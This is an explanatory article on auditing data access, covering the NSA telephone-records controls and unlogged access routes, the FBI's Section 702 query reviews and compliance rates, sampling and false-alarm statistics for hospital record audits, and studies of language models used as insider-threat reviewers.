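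Other planned checks are missing from Alexander's account. In July 2006 the NSA's compliance office said it would carry out periodic "super audits" of searches. The inspector general intended to do a full audit, with testing, once the programme had been running long enough. Alexander's list of what the inspector general did between 2006 and 2009 includes reviewing incidents and attending meetings, but not the full audit, and emptywheel concluded that it did not happen.

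The audit of early 2009 is the earliest check recorded in these documents that compared every search with the approvals. It covered twelve weeks of searches and came about two years late, after a spot check had already found violations. An earlier comparison may have gone unrecorded, but the government had a strong reason to mention one, because it was trying to persuade the court not to end or restrict the programme.

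Reconciliation in 2007 would also have relied on a faulty list of approvals. Between May 2006 and February 2009, the station table marked about 3,000 American numbers as approved although the general counsel's office had not reviewed them. The agency had passed about 600 of these to the FBI and CIA before the court's first order, and staff added them to give the new programme a quick start. Most of the others came from later intelligence reports. Any search for these numbers would have matched an approval in the table, so an auditor could have found the error only by checking each American number's approval for a record of the lawyers' review.

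### Blocking unapproved numbers

On 20 February 2009 the NSA installed a software block called the Emphatic Access Restriction. The chaining software now refused any unapproved number as a seed, so a mistake like the three analysts' would no longer return anyone's contacts. Alexander had said that a few staff would be able to bypass the block temporarily in urgent cases where a coordinator had approved a number but the system did not yet show the approval.

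The block also ended a practice that the agency had never fully described to the court. The NSA called the different numbers or accounts used by one person correlated selectors. If officials approved one of them, analysts could search for the others without separate approval. The block checked each number individually, so analysts could no longer do this. Before matching searches to approvals, an auditor has to know whether an approval covers a person or a single number. If it covers a person, the auditor needs a reliable record of which numbers belong to that person. If it covers a single number, a search for the same person's second telephone is an exception.

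The block checked only the first number in a chain. In June 2009 the agency was still testing software to stop analysts from going more than three steps beyond it. The "data integrity" analysts, who prepared the records for use, had permission to test their work with unapproved numbers, but the block stopped them too. The agency warned that this could lead to badly formatted data and planned to exempt them.

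The block also did not by itself deal with software that searched the archive automatically. On 19 February, the day before the agency installed the block, staff confirmed that a widely available lookup tool had been querying the archive with unapproved numbers. When an analyst entered a number, the tool reported how many contacts and calls that number had, with the dates of the first and last. It combined results from the telephone archive with those from other collections, so analysts who had no permission to use the archive had been drawing on it without knowing. The tool reached the archive with its own digital certificate, which the agency revoked on 20 February.

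### The end-to-end review

Alexander had ordered a review of the whole system, and the reviewers reported on 25 June 2009. They took 93 requirements from the court documents and drew a diagram of how call records moved through the agency, from delivery to intelligence report. They then tested eight main components and 248 smaller ones against the requirements. They found nine new areas of concern, several of which involved access to the data or search results in ways that nobody had been checking.

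One database held individual call records, which analysts used to see when a call took place and how long it lasted. The database had logged searches since May 2006, but the compliance office did not know it existed and first audited it in February 2009. The log was also hard to audit because analysts were allowed to search for numbers one or two steps away from an approved seed, so a permitted search might contain a number that had not itself been approved. The log did not always show which seed the analyst had started from, and the agency had to add that field before auditors could tell permitted searches from improper ones. Audits of samples from the earlier years found no improper searches.

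Another was a database that let about 200 analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center see search results before the NSA had removed details about Americans. The arrangement was older than the court's first order, and nobody had changed it to fit the new rules. In the summer of 2008 the NSA removed the link that these outside analysts used, but anyone who had kept the web address could still get in.

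The routes had escaped review for different reasons:

| Route | Why reviewers missed it | What the NSA did |
|---|---|---|
| Alert list | staff did not count it as access to the archive | shut it down, 24 January 2009 |
| Lookup tool | results did not show which collection they came from | revoked its certificate, 20 February |
| Database of individual calls | compliance office did not know of it | began audits, February |
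| Test version of a new search tool | developers did not know it reached the archive | blocked it, 19 March |
| Results shared with other agencies | arrangement predated the court's rules | closed outside accounts, 12 June |

The NSA's review blames no single cause, but says that operational, technical, legal and oversight staff lacked a shared understanding of the whole programme, and that oversight had concentrated on what analysts did with the data. The table supports this explanation, because in at least three of the five cases somebody at the agency knew about the route but had not connected it with the court's rules.

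### From 2009 to the end of bulk collection

In March 2009 the court began approving numbers itself. While this lasted, no analyst could approve a search, so the programme had the separation of duties that managers had said they could not staff. The agency audited samples of searches every week, and by June it had found no further violations among staff authorised to search the archive. That is roughly what one would expect with the block in place, and it is little evidence about routes that the block did not cover.

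The NSA took longer to introduce controls on technical staff, and began requiring them to log their access only in July 2009, according to emptywheel's notes on the government's later filings. In 2012, according to the same notes, the agency was still finding data on its servers that the data integrity analysts had handled, though some of it may have dated from before the court's first order. If so, a review of 248 components had missed some copies.

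After the favourable reviews of 2010, the inspector general examined the controls on the archive again at the request of members of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He reported on 20 February 2015, nine months before bulk collection ended. When the NSA released that report and two others in 2016, it said they confirmed there had been no intentional violations. The NSA's summary includes no test results for the telephone archive. The absence of intentional violations would not show that the controls worked, because the government had also described the failures of 2009 as unintentional.

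### Access that nobody classes as access

Reconciliation can test only the events that are logged, and somebody has to decide which events to log. Suppose Dunne's agency also has a program that compares each day's new calls with a list of fifty numbers and emails her when it finds a match. Pryce has approved six of the fifty. If the program writes nothing to the access log, the March log still has eight entries and the auditor still finds three exceptions, however many unapproved numbers are on the list.

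When a person or program uses the data without leaving a log entry, reconciliation does not test that use. Better matching does not reduce the number of untested uses, and neither does checking every entry instead of a sample.

An auditor can look for access that the log misses by starting from the data instead of the log. The auditor first lists every place that holds the data, including copies, summaries, test systems and the feed that delivers new records, and then every account, program and certificate that can read from each place. The second list should come from the system's own settings, because staff may leave out a route that they do not think of as access. The auditor can then use each route once, with a harmless test number, and check whether an entry appears in the log. At the NSA, this test would probably have exposed the lookup tool, which reached the archive without notifying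 its users.

Decisions about which access routes the rules cover also need review by someone who did not make them. NSA lawyers decided in a day that the alert list fell outside the court's rule. The court had no chance to disagree for more than two and a half years, because the reports it received described the list as made up of approved numbers. In 2009 the government offered, among other changes, to have Department of Justice lawyers review and approve every new automated query process before the agency used it.

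## How do auditors judge whether a search had a valid reason?

An auditor of the NSA's telephone archive could compare each search with a list of approved numbers. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has no such list for the e-mails, calls and messages it holds under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Its staff may search for any name, address or number, including an American's, if they have a good enough reason, so the auditor has to judge the reason.

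Section 702, which Congress enacted in 2008, lets the government obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American telephone and internet companies without a separate court order for each target. The government may not target Americans, but it collects their messages when they communicate with a target. The FBI received data on about 3.67 per cent of the targets in 2024, and between 1,500 and 2,500 of its staff searched that data in the year from 20 April 2024. These figures come from the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). Congress ordered the report, which describes in detail how reviewers check the searches.

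### The query standard

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the FBI's search rules every year. Under these rules a search, or query, must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence information. Broadly, this means information that helps the United States protect itself against foreign threats or conduct its foreign affairs. The rules set three tests, known together as the query standard:

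- **Purpose:** the person must be looking for foreign intelligence.
- **Justification:** the person must have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some.
- **Design:** the search must be narrow enough to avoid retrieving other information unnecessarily.

Suppose an FBI agent, Marsh, is investigating a foreign spy who has been writing to people at an American laboratory. If Marsh searched for everyone on the staff list, his purpose would be proper, but he would have no specific facts about most of them. If a witness said the spy had approached one engineer, Marsh would have a specific fact about her. A search for her surname might still fail the design test if the name was common, so he should use her e-mail address.

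FBI staff have run searches much like the one for the whole laboratory. From about 2016, Justice Department reviewers found more and more violations. Many were in "batch jobs", which ran a long list of terms under a single justification. Each term must meet the standard separately, so one bad decision could cause thousands of violations. One batch covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and another covered people arrested during the protests of summer 2020.

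The standard sets no probability threshold for "reasonably likely". In 2018 the court found that the FBI and its Justice Department reviewers had no common understanding of the phrase, and in 2021 it called the FBI's reading "unreasonably lenient". An auditor who shared the FBI's reading would have passed searches that the department's reviewers failed. In November 2021 the department issued detailed guidance with examples of proper and improper searches.

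### From a menu of reasons to a lawyer's approval

The court also objected in 2018 that the FBI, unlike the three other agencies with access to the raw data, did not make staff write down why they were searching for an American. In 2019 the FBI changed its systems so that users had to label each search term as American or not, and could not see the content of any results for an American until they gave a reason.

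However, users could pick the reason from a drop-down menu, with entries such as the subject of an investigation. In 2021 the court doubted that a menu choice amounted to a written statement of facts. An auditor could learn from it what kind of case Marsh was working on, but not what connected the engineer to the spy. In autumn 2021 the FBI began to require an explanation in the user's own words.

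Some users still found ways to open search results without writing a reason, so in September 2023 the FBI began requiring one before a search could run. A reason written beforehand is also better evidence, because the writer cannot fit it to what the search found.

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which Congress passed in April 2024, added a requirement that an FBI supervisor or attorney approve each search for an American beforehand, unless the search could help avert a threat of death or serious injury. The FBI has so far let only attorneys give this approval. The user must enter the approver's name and the date before searching, and an approval lasts at most 180 days. The Deputy Director must approve searches for politicians, political organisations and the news media. With narrow exceptions, the law also bans searches made only to find evidence of a crime.

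Prior approval is a weak check if the approver never refuses. Paul Abbate, the FBI's Deputy Director until January 2025, told the Inspector General that he had declined several sensitive searches, and another witness remembered "two or three". The FBI keeps no record of refused requests, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate like the 23 per cent that the NSA reported in 2006. The Inspector General recommended keeping such a record. The FBI replied that this would take resources without further protecting Americans' privacy. The Inspector General answered that a spreadsheet would be enough, which seems right for so few requests.

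### How reviewers examine a search

The Justice Department's National Security Division, which is outside the FBI and represents the government before the surveillance court, is the main reviewer. The 2024 law required the department to audit every search that the FBI labels as being for an American, within 180 days. The FBI's own Office of Internal Auditing, created in 2020, has been reading all of these searches too. Between them, the two offices do the following:

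1. Collect the FBI's search logs every week. The division's lawyers cannot log in to the search systems themselves.
2. Compare each log entry with its approval form. They check that the approver had the authority, that the term is the one approved, and that the user applied any agreed limiter, such as a range of dates.
3. Check whether the user correctly labelled the term as American and, where relevant, as sensitive.
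4. Read the written reason and apply the tests of purpose, justification and design.
5. Look for missing facts in FBI records, or e-mail the user or the user's office lawyer.
6. Decide whether the search complied. The division consults the FBI's lawyers and reports violations to the court and Congress.

A program could do much of the work of comparing the log with the approval form, but assessing the stated reason takes judgement. If Marsh wrote only that the engineer was "a possible contact", the reviewer would need to ask why he thought so. If he wrote that a witness saw the spy invite her to dinner and ask about her research, those facts would support a search if the case file confirmed them. The Inspector General describes reviewers gathering extra records when the log is not enough, but does not report how often they trace a stated fact to its source.

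A user's explanation sent weeks after a search is weaker evidence than one written before it. Reviewers often depend on later explanations for searches labelled as foreign, because the FBI does not require written reasons for those. Some users cannot remember why they searched. Since June 2023, one mid-sized field office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for every search. Its staff told the Inspector General that the work was manageable.

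### What counts as a violation

The division examined about 9,089 searches labelled as American that FBI staff made between 20 April 2024 and 20 April 2025. It found 127 violations:

| Fault | Searches |
|---|---|
| No current approval from an attorney | 49 |
| Mistyped search term | 37 |
| Too few facts to justify the search | 18 |
| Approved limiter left off, or term too broad | 13 |
| No approval from the Deputy Director | 7 |
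| Inadequate written statement in an urgent case | 3 |

A search for a mistyped address violates the query standard because the FBI has no facts about whoever uses that address. Reviewers could have found 106 of the 127 violations by comparing the log with the approval form. They rejected the factual justification for only 18 searches, or about one in 500, and one of those was an error in how the user had entered the search.

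That figure is very low, though FBI lawyers had already approved nearly all of the searches, using the same guidance as the later reviewers. The two groups' agreement is some evidence that the reasons were sound, but it would not reveal a mistake they shared, like the one NSA staff and their overseers shared about the alert list.

The full review also depends on the label the user chooses. If Marsh marks an American's address as foreign, he can run the search without an approval or a written reason, and the division reviews it only if it falls within a sample. The division checked about 11,000 searches labelled as foreign and found that 66, or 0.6 per cent, were for Americans. One user, who had relied on outdated guidance, made 37 of them. The opposite mistake, labelling a foreigner as American, does not count as a violation because it only adds protection.

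### Counting the searches

Every year, the government publishes an estimate of the number of FBI searches for Americans. The Inspector General reproduces the figures up to 2024. The 2025 figure comes from an FBI letter to Congress described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*, and presumably uses the same twelve-month reporting period as the earlier figures.

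| Year to the end of November | Searches for Americans | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | +248% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

The FBI removes repeated searches for the same term before it reports these totals. If Marsh searched for the engineer's address three times, the yearly total would rise by one, but the division would have three searches to review. This helps explain why the division reviewed 9,089 searches when the nearest yearly total was 5,518, although the two periods also differ. Dividing the 127 violations by 5,518 would therefore give a meaningless rate.

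The 2021 total is a poor baseline because most of that year's increase came from batch jobs in one investigation into foreign hackers' attempts to break into American infrastructure. The 2022 total was still 86 per cent lower than the 2020 total.

Much of the fall came from changes to the software. Until mid-2021, a search across the FBI's databases included Section 702 data unless the user excluded it, so staff often searched it without meaning to. The FBI reversed the default in June and August 2021. In April 2022, the court said this was the only apparent explanation for a steep decline over the three months after the change. The FBI also began to require a lawyer's approval for large batch jobs in June 2021, and for all batch jobs in September 2023. Lawyers approved 51 batch jobs between March and May 2022, and none between December 2023 and February 2024.

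### What the compliance rates measure

The best-known compliance rates come from two offices that examined different sets of searches:

| Measured by | Searches examined | Period | Met the query standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI Office of Internal Auditing | sample of 2,159 | April 2020 to March 2021 | 82% |
| FBI Office of Internal Auditing | sample of 558 | July 2021 to March 2022 | 96% |
| National Security Division | all 9,089 labelled American | April 2024 to April 2025 | 99.3% |

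The division's better-known figure of 98.6 per cent reflects all 127 violations, including missing approvals. The Inspector General quoted it in October 2025 but did not check any individual searches, so it is still the division's own measurement.

The FBI presented its second audit as a test of whether its reforms had worked. Both audits included searches of data collected under individual court orders as well as Section 702. The 14-point gain is too large to be chance if the samples were random, but the audits differed slightly. Searches for Americans made up 64 per cent of the first sample and 80 per cent of the second. According to division staff, the FBI's auditors had also become better at applying the standard by the second audit.

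The division's own figures show the same improvement. The share of reviewed searches that failed the standard fell from about 9.4 per cent in 2021 to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and to less than 1 per cent in the year from April 2024.

A compliance rate does not rise just because staff make fewer searches, but it does rise if the kinds of search most often improper are prevented. If staff make 900 deliberate searches, 20 of them improper, and 100 accidental ones, all improper, the compliance rate is 88 per cent. If new software then prevents every accidental search, the rate rises to almost 98 per cent, even though staff have no better reasons for their deliberate searches. The FBI's change of default worked in this way. It benefited Americans because staff accidentally searched for fewer of them, but the improved rate is only weak evidence about the quality of the reasons for the remaining searches.

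The rate kept rising after the default changed, so something else probably helped. The Inspector General gives some of the credit to written reasons, because they make staff think about the standard before searching. Training and approval by lawyers may have helped too. The FBI introduced so many reforms within a few years that the Inspector General did not try to measure the effect of each.

Staff may also have learned to write reasons that pass review. The FBI has given them guidance on writing reasons, and its auditors developed a program, Query Assistant, that rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk. The developers were exploring machine learning to help users write the reason. A program like this could show an agent that his facts are too weak to justify a search, or help him make weak facts sound adequate. The compliance rate would rise either way. Auditors could tell which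 had happened by taking a random sample of reasons and tracing each stated fact to a document that existed before the search.

The share of searches that find anything is a useful comparison because it does not depend on how well someone wrote the reason. Nextgov/FCW reported that, according to the FBI's letter, 38 per cent of searches returned Section 702 information in 2024 and 28 per cent did in 2025. Not all of that information is foreign intelligence, so the share of searches that found foreign intelligence in 2025 was at most 28 per cent. The other searches may still have been proper, because "reasonably likely" need not mean more likely than not, and the FBI holds only a small part of the collection. But the share fell between the two years, whereas one would expect it to rise if agents had been searching on stronger facts.

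Auditing may also discourage proper searches. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the Inspector General they worried that staff were avoiding searches that might reveal a threat. They blamed the paperwork, repeated questions from auditors and fear of discipline. No one who ran searches admitted to being reluctant, though some had heard of colleagues who were. An audit of the search log cannot show whether staff are avoiding searches, because the log records only the searches they ran.

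### Searches for Americans at the NSA

The NSA handles its Section 702 searches for information about Americans more like searches of the old telephone archive. It approves particular terms for its analysts to use, and the National Security Division reviews every approved term. Auditors can therefore assess the terms separately from checking that analysts used only approved ones.

Most of the NSA inspector general's published findings, such as the missing system control and the analyst's unapproved daily searches, concern failures of that second kind. Reconciliation could catch such searches without anyone reading the analyst's reasons. The findings do not include a compliance rate that can be compared with the FBI's.

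### Filters that worked as searches

The FBI's main search system has a filter that lets users pick one person from those in contact with a target and read that person's communications. Suppose Marsh retrieves the spy's 4,000 messages, which he is allowed to do, and then picks the engineer from the list of participants. He sees her messages with the spy, much as if he had searched for her by name.

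The rules on searching for Americans are there to stop the FBI from singling out a person without good reason. The filter singles her out, which is a reason to treat its use as a new search even though Marsh could have read all 4,000 messages anyway. The National Security Division learned of the filter in about August 2024 and concluded that each use was a separate search.

The system had not recorded these uses of the filter or prompted users for approvals or written reasons, so any filtering for an American probably broke the rules. The division thought most uses would have met the query standard if the original search did, because the filter only narrowed the results. That inference is reasonable, but nobody could check it without a log. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, changed it to record each use as a search, and later switched it back on.

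A similar problem seems to have arisen with filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the surveillance court approved another year of collection on 17 March 2026, but that the judge raised concerns about the tools. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* cites a New York Times report that the court ordered the agencies to rebuild the tools. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing. These accounts are second-hand because the government had not published the ruling by late October, more than a month after a legal deadline.

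The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that over 99 per cent of the bureau's searches were compliant, in testimony quoted by Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* The Inspector General's report partly supports him. It found that the FBI had carried out all the search reforms in the 2024 law and that the mass searches of earlier years appeared to have stopped. A government fact sheet dated eight days after the court's ruling gave a compliance rate of 98.9 per cent but, as IBTimes UK notes, did not mention the court's findings.

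The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute that campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, argues that nobody knows how many searches for Americans the FBI made in 2024 and 2025, or how many of them were abuses. Demand Progress, another campaign group, says the government kept no audit trail for the filtered searches.

The critics are right about the numbers. Unrecorded uses of a filter are missing from both the yearly totals and the searches that the division reviewed, so the 98.6 per cent figure covers only searches that the FBI recorded and labelled as American. But no public evidence shows that staff used the filters to look up Americans without a valid reason. Most uses may have been harmless, though the missing records make it hard to say more. The NSA's alert list had gone unreviewed in a similar way.

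### Two offices reading the same searches

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the National Security Division and the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing were largely duplicating each other's work by both reviewing every search labelled as American. It recommended that the division keep reviewing them all, because it was independent of the FBI and had to report violations to the court. It also recommended that the FBI's auditors sample these searches or examine matters the division did not cover.

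When two reviewers judge the same searches separately, their disagreements show how consistently people apply a standard. Here the division consulted the FBI auditors' worksheet before contacting users, and each office's conclusions could influence the other's. The Inspector General therefore decided that comparing their results was impractical, so although each search was reviewed twice, the FBI did not learn how often two reviewers would disagree.

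The internal office's national security unit was also short of staff, with three employees, three contract auditors and more than a dozen empty posts. In March 2025 the FBI told staff that the office would become part of the Inspection Division and lose its own assistant director, who resigned the next month. In October 2025 the Inspector General described the move as a reorganisation awaiting the Justice Department's approval, though it is sometimes mistaken for a closure. Staff said their duties had not changed.

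Patel told Congress that the FBI had introduced a "continuous double audit" during his tenure. According to the Inspector General, both offices began reviewing every such search after the law passed in April 2024, before Patel became director.

### Section 702 after its expiry date

The 2024 law extended Section 702 until 20 April 2026. Congress postponed the expiry by ten days, as Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reports, and then by another 45 days. On 11 June the House rejected a further short extension by 218 votes to 198, and Section 702 lapsed the next day.

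Collection continued after the law lapsed because the court's order of 17 March remains valid for a year. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in late 2026 that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. The law was still lapsed on 4 December, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) described an unresolved argument over whether to renew it through the annual defence bill.

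The Justice Department's duty to audit every search for an American was set to expire by 20 April 2026. The Inspector General recommended that its National Security Division continue the audits anyway, and the FBI said in September 2025 that it would keep working with the division to review every search.

A bill that the House passed in April 2026 would have added a third reviewer, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, to examine the FBI's searches for Americans every month. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports that the FBI would have had to send that office a written justification for each search. The Senate voted against taking up the bill. A third office reading the same reasons would add little if it relied on the same logs, because it too would miss unrecorded searches.

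Some members of Congress want a judge to approve each search for an American in advance. A federal district court has held that the Constitution requires a warrant for such searches even when the government collected the data lawfully, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. Intelligence officials object that a warrant rule would make the data less useful and endanger national security. Under such a rule, a judge outside the FBI would assess the facts before each search, and auditors could compare the searches with the warrants.

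## How many accesses must be checked to find misuse?

Justice Department lawyers could read every search the FBI labelled as being for an American because there were only about 9,000 in a year. A large hospital's log is far too long for that, so its auditors have to choose entries at random or use software to pick out suspicious ones.

Much of the public evidence on how well these methods work comes from hospitals, where staff need broad access and snooping is common. At one large American medical centre, the monitoring system flagged 444 employees for unauthorised access in seven months of 2018, according to *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*.

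### Random samples

Suppose a hospital's log contains 100,000 accesses, of which 20 are improper, and an auditor checks 1,000 at random. The auditor checks 1 per cent of the log, so each improper access has a 99 per cent chance of being missed. The chance of missing all 20 is about 0.99 to the power of 20, or 82 per cent, which leaves about an 18 per cent chance of finding any misuse.

In general, let *N* be the number of accesses, *K* the number that are improper and *n* the size of the sample. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Then:

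P(at least one found) = 1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*K*

The exact formula subtracts from 1 the share of possible samples that contain only proper accesses. The approximation treats the chances of missing each improper access as independent, which makes almost no difference here. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one improper access, (1 − *n*/*N*)^20 must equal 0.05. *n*/*N* is then about 0.139, so the auditor must check about 13,900 accesses.

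| Improper accesses in 100,000 | Chance that a sample of 1,000 finds one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95,000 |
| 5 | 5% | 45,100 |
| 20 | 18% | 13,900 |
| 100 | 63% | 2,950 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 300 |

Even the sample of 13,900 would contain, on average, only about three of the 20 improper accesses. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding all 20, the auditor would have to check about 99,700 accesses, nearly the whole log.

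These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every improper access. If the reviewer recognises only a fraction *r* of them, *n*/*N* in the approximation becomes *rn*/*N*. A reviewer who misses half would need to check about 27,800 accesses instead of 13,900.

Few hospitals could do that much checking. *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) explains that a security officer may have to make several phone calls, interview the employee's supervisor and look through several computer systems to settle one case. Officers can generally examine no more than a few hundred cases in a review period. A sample of 300 would have about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of the 20.

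A small sample is enough to estimate an error rate when errors are common. If 5 per cent of accesses broke a rule, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 violations, and the auditor could estimate the rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The size of the log hardly affects this margin. The FBI's auditors could therefore estimate a compliance rate from a few hundred searches.

The same sample gives little information about rare misuse. If an auditor checks 1,000 accesses and finds no misuse, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In a log of 100,000 accesses, that would be 300 improper ones.

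### False alarms

Software can score every access and send the most suspicious to a reviewer. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of misuse and wrongly flags 1 per cent of proper accesses. In the same log of 100,000 accesses, it would flag 18 of the 20 improper ones and about 1,000 of the 99,980 proper ones. The reviewer would get about 1,018 alerts, of which 18, or 1.8 per cent, would be actual misuse.

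The false alarms outnumber the true ones because proper accesses are so much more common. Let *p* be the share of accesses that are improper, known as the base rate, *d* the share of misuse that the detector catches, and *f* the share of proper accesses that it wrongly flags. Then:

share of alerts that are true = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

For half the alerts to be true, *f* would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.018 per cent. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) reports that Stefan Axelsson warned of this problem in 2000, but that people still have no clear idea how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be. The detector for malicious computer commands described in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) produced far more false alarms than its developers expected, which they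 later traced to the base rate.

The detector is still useful, because 18 of the 1,018 accesses it flags are improper, compared with an average of 0.2 in a random sample of the same size. But a single alert is weak evidence against an employee, because about 98 in 100 alerts are false.

Accuracy, the share of all accesses that a detector classifies correctly, does not reveal this problem. *Securing electronic health records against insider threats* reports 99 per cent accuracy on data from a UK hospital. The imaginary detector would also score 99 per cent on the log of 100,000 accesses, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.98 per cent.

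### Looking for the reason in other records

Many hospitals use fixed rules to flag suspicious accesses. For example, UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that combines staff records with the access log to flag employees who open the record of a co-worker, relative, neighbour or VIP. Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems*, tested such rules on 8 million accesses from one week. Five simple clinical reasons explained between 16 and 43 per cent of the flagged accesses. These are minimum figures, since the other flagged accesses may have had reasons that the researchers did not test for.

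Fabbri and LeFevre turned the search for innocent reasons into its own method, explanation-based auditing. A program looks for a chain of records connecting the patient to the employee who opened the chart. The simplest chain is an appointment between the two. The program passes any access without such a chain to a reviewer.

Suppose a patient called Ellis has an appointment with Dr Lind on 3 March, and four accesses to her record follow:

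| Date | Employee | Link to Ellis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Dr Lind | had the appointment | explained |
| 3 March | Roy, nurse | works with Lind, who had the appointment | explained |
| 10 March | Dr Lind | had opened the record before | explained |
| 11 March | Moss, billing clerk | none found | sent to reviewer |

Moss may be a neighbour who opened Ellis's record out of curiosity, or she may have been answering a billing query recorded in another system. The reviewer has to find out which. If nobody does and Moss opens the record again the next day, the program will treat the first access as an explanation for the second. A safer rule would count an earlier access only if it had an explanation of its own.

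Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on a week of Michigan's logs, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 employees. The hospital's database did not record who worked with whom, so they used the first six days of the log to group employees who opened the same patients' records. Their explanations covered over 94 per cent of the seventh day's accesses.

Most of those were repeat accesses, which are easy to explain. For an employee's first access to a given patient, appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11 per cent, largely because those records usually name the doctor but not the nurses. Adding laboratory, medication and radiology records and the working groups raised the figure on the seventh day to 73 per cent.

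The wider explanations also covered accesses that nobody had made. To test for this, the researchers created a false log that paired employees with patients at random. With the extra records added, one version of the method explained about one invented access for every two real ones. Real snoopers would probably be harder to catch than these random pairs, because they choose people they know or have heard of, who may be patients in their own department. The study had no list of known violations, so it could not measure how many the method would catch.

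If the seventh day was typical, up to 270,000 accesses a week would have no explanation. Many came from staff who work across the hospital, such as anaesthetists and nurses who help with intravenous lines. The same problem affected radiology and pharmacy until the researchers added records of requests to those departments. A hospital could add more records like these, but it would still have far too many unexplained accesses for its officers to investigate.

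A later study, *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2012), added patients' diagnoses, on the hypothesis that particular employees treat particular conditions. Diagnoses can explain more of the legitimate accesses, leaving fewer for the compliance officer to check. They could also make an access look legitimate when a cancer nurse looks up a neighbour who has cancer.

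### Detectors trained on past cases

A learned detector looks for patterns in accesses that people have already judged. In 2011, Boxwala, Kim and colleagues took two months of hospital logs and described each access by 26 features that seemed relevant. Privacy officers labelled 1,291 accesses as suspicious or appropriate, and the researchers trained two kinds of statistical model on them. The models caught 76 and 79 per cent of 58 inappropriate accesses from outside this set. Because all 58 were inappropriate, the test could not measure a false-alarm rate.

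Menon and colleagues extended this work to a larger set of 34.1 million accesses at two Boston hospitals over six months of 2009. Security experts had labelled 1,504 of them, finding about one violation for every seven proper accesses. The features included whether the employee and patient shared a surname, and whether the patient was a VIP. The researchers adapted collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products, to learn which kinds of employee were likely to open which kinds of record improperly.

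A score called AUROC measured how well each model ranked the accesses. It is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen proper access, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A standard statistical model scored 0.97 and collaborative filtering scored 0.99.

A score of 0.99 means that, on average, 1 per cent of proper accesses rank above a given violation. In a log of 100,000 accesses, about 1,000 would rank above the violation, several times what an officer can investigate. This assumes that the detector would do as well on the whole log as it did on the labelled cases, which is doubtful.

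The officers tended to label the most obvious violations. They also identified suspicious employees first and then sampled those employees' accesses, so for each employee in the labelled set, either all the accesses were violations or none were. A model could have scored almost perfectly by memorising which employees had violations. The researchers removed the names of employees and patients to prevent this, but they kept features such as the employee's type of job, so some of the score may still come from recognising people instead of improper accesses.

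The hospitals still found the earlier study's models useful. They investigated some of the accesses the models flagged, and one employee faced dismissal as a result. The security officers valued a list of accesses to check more than a further gain in accuracy.

### Language models as reviewers

Large language models can read e-mails, tickets and chat messages as well as log entries, so they could gather evidence that a simpler detector would miss. Researchers have mostly tested them on simulated companies. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulates a company with three misbehaving employees and 51 days of records. Of the 2,904 records, 106 showed misconduct. Ten language models picked out suspicious activity and then gave verdicts on it.

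Eight of the ten models got the same score for picking out suspicious activity, but they differed in their verdicts. Even among models with equally accurate verdicts, false-alarm rates differed by a factor of around a hundred. A hospital that chose a model only by the accuracy of its verdicts could end up with more false alarms than its reviewers could check.

In one of Flynt's scenarios, an attacker tricks an employee over the phone and then logs in to the employee's account. The stronger models recognised that the employee was a victim, while the weaker ones noticed the attack but blamed the employee. Flynt also found that a rule requiring two different warning signs could never catch an employee whose only fault was leaving a password in shared code.

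Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, examined a different use of a language model. The model learns from written summaries of ordinary workers' days, then flags any day whose summary it predicts poorly. The data came from CERT, a widely used set of simulated workplace logs that includes scripted cases of insider misuse.

The summaries described what each worker did, along with details such as the worker's place in the organisation and simulated personality. Angdembay compared each insider's days of misconduct with the same person's normal days. When the score counted every part of the summary, it partly measured who the worker was, and its AUROC was 0.68. Counting only the worker's actions raised the AUROC to 0.85.

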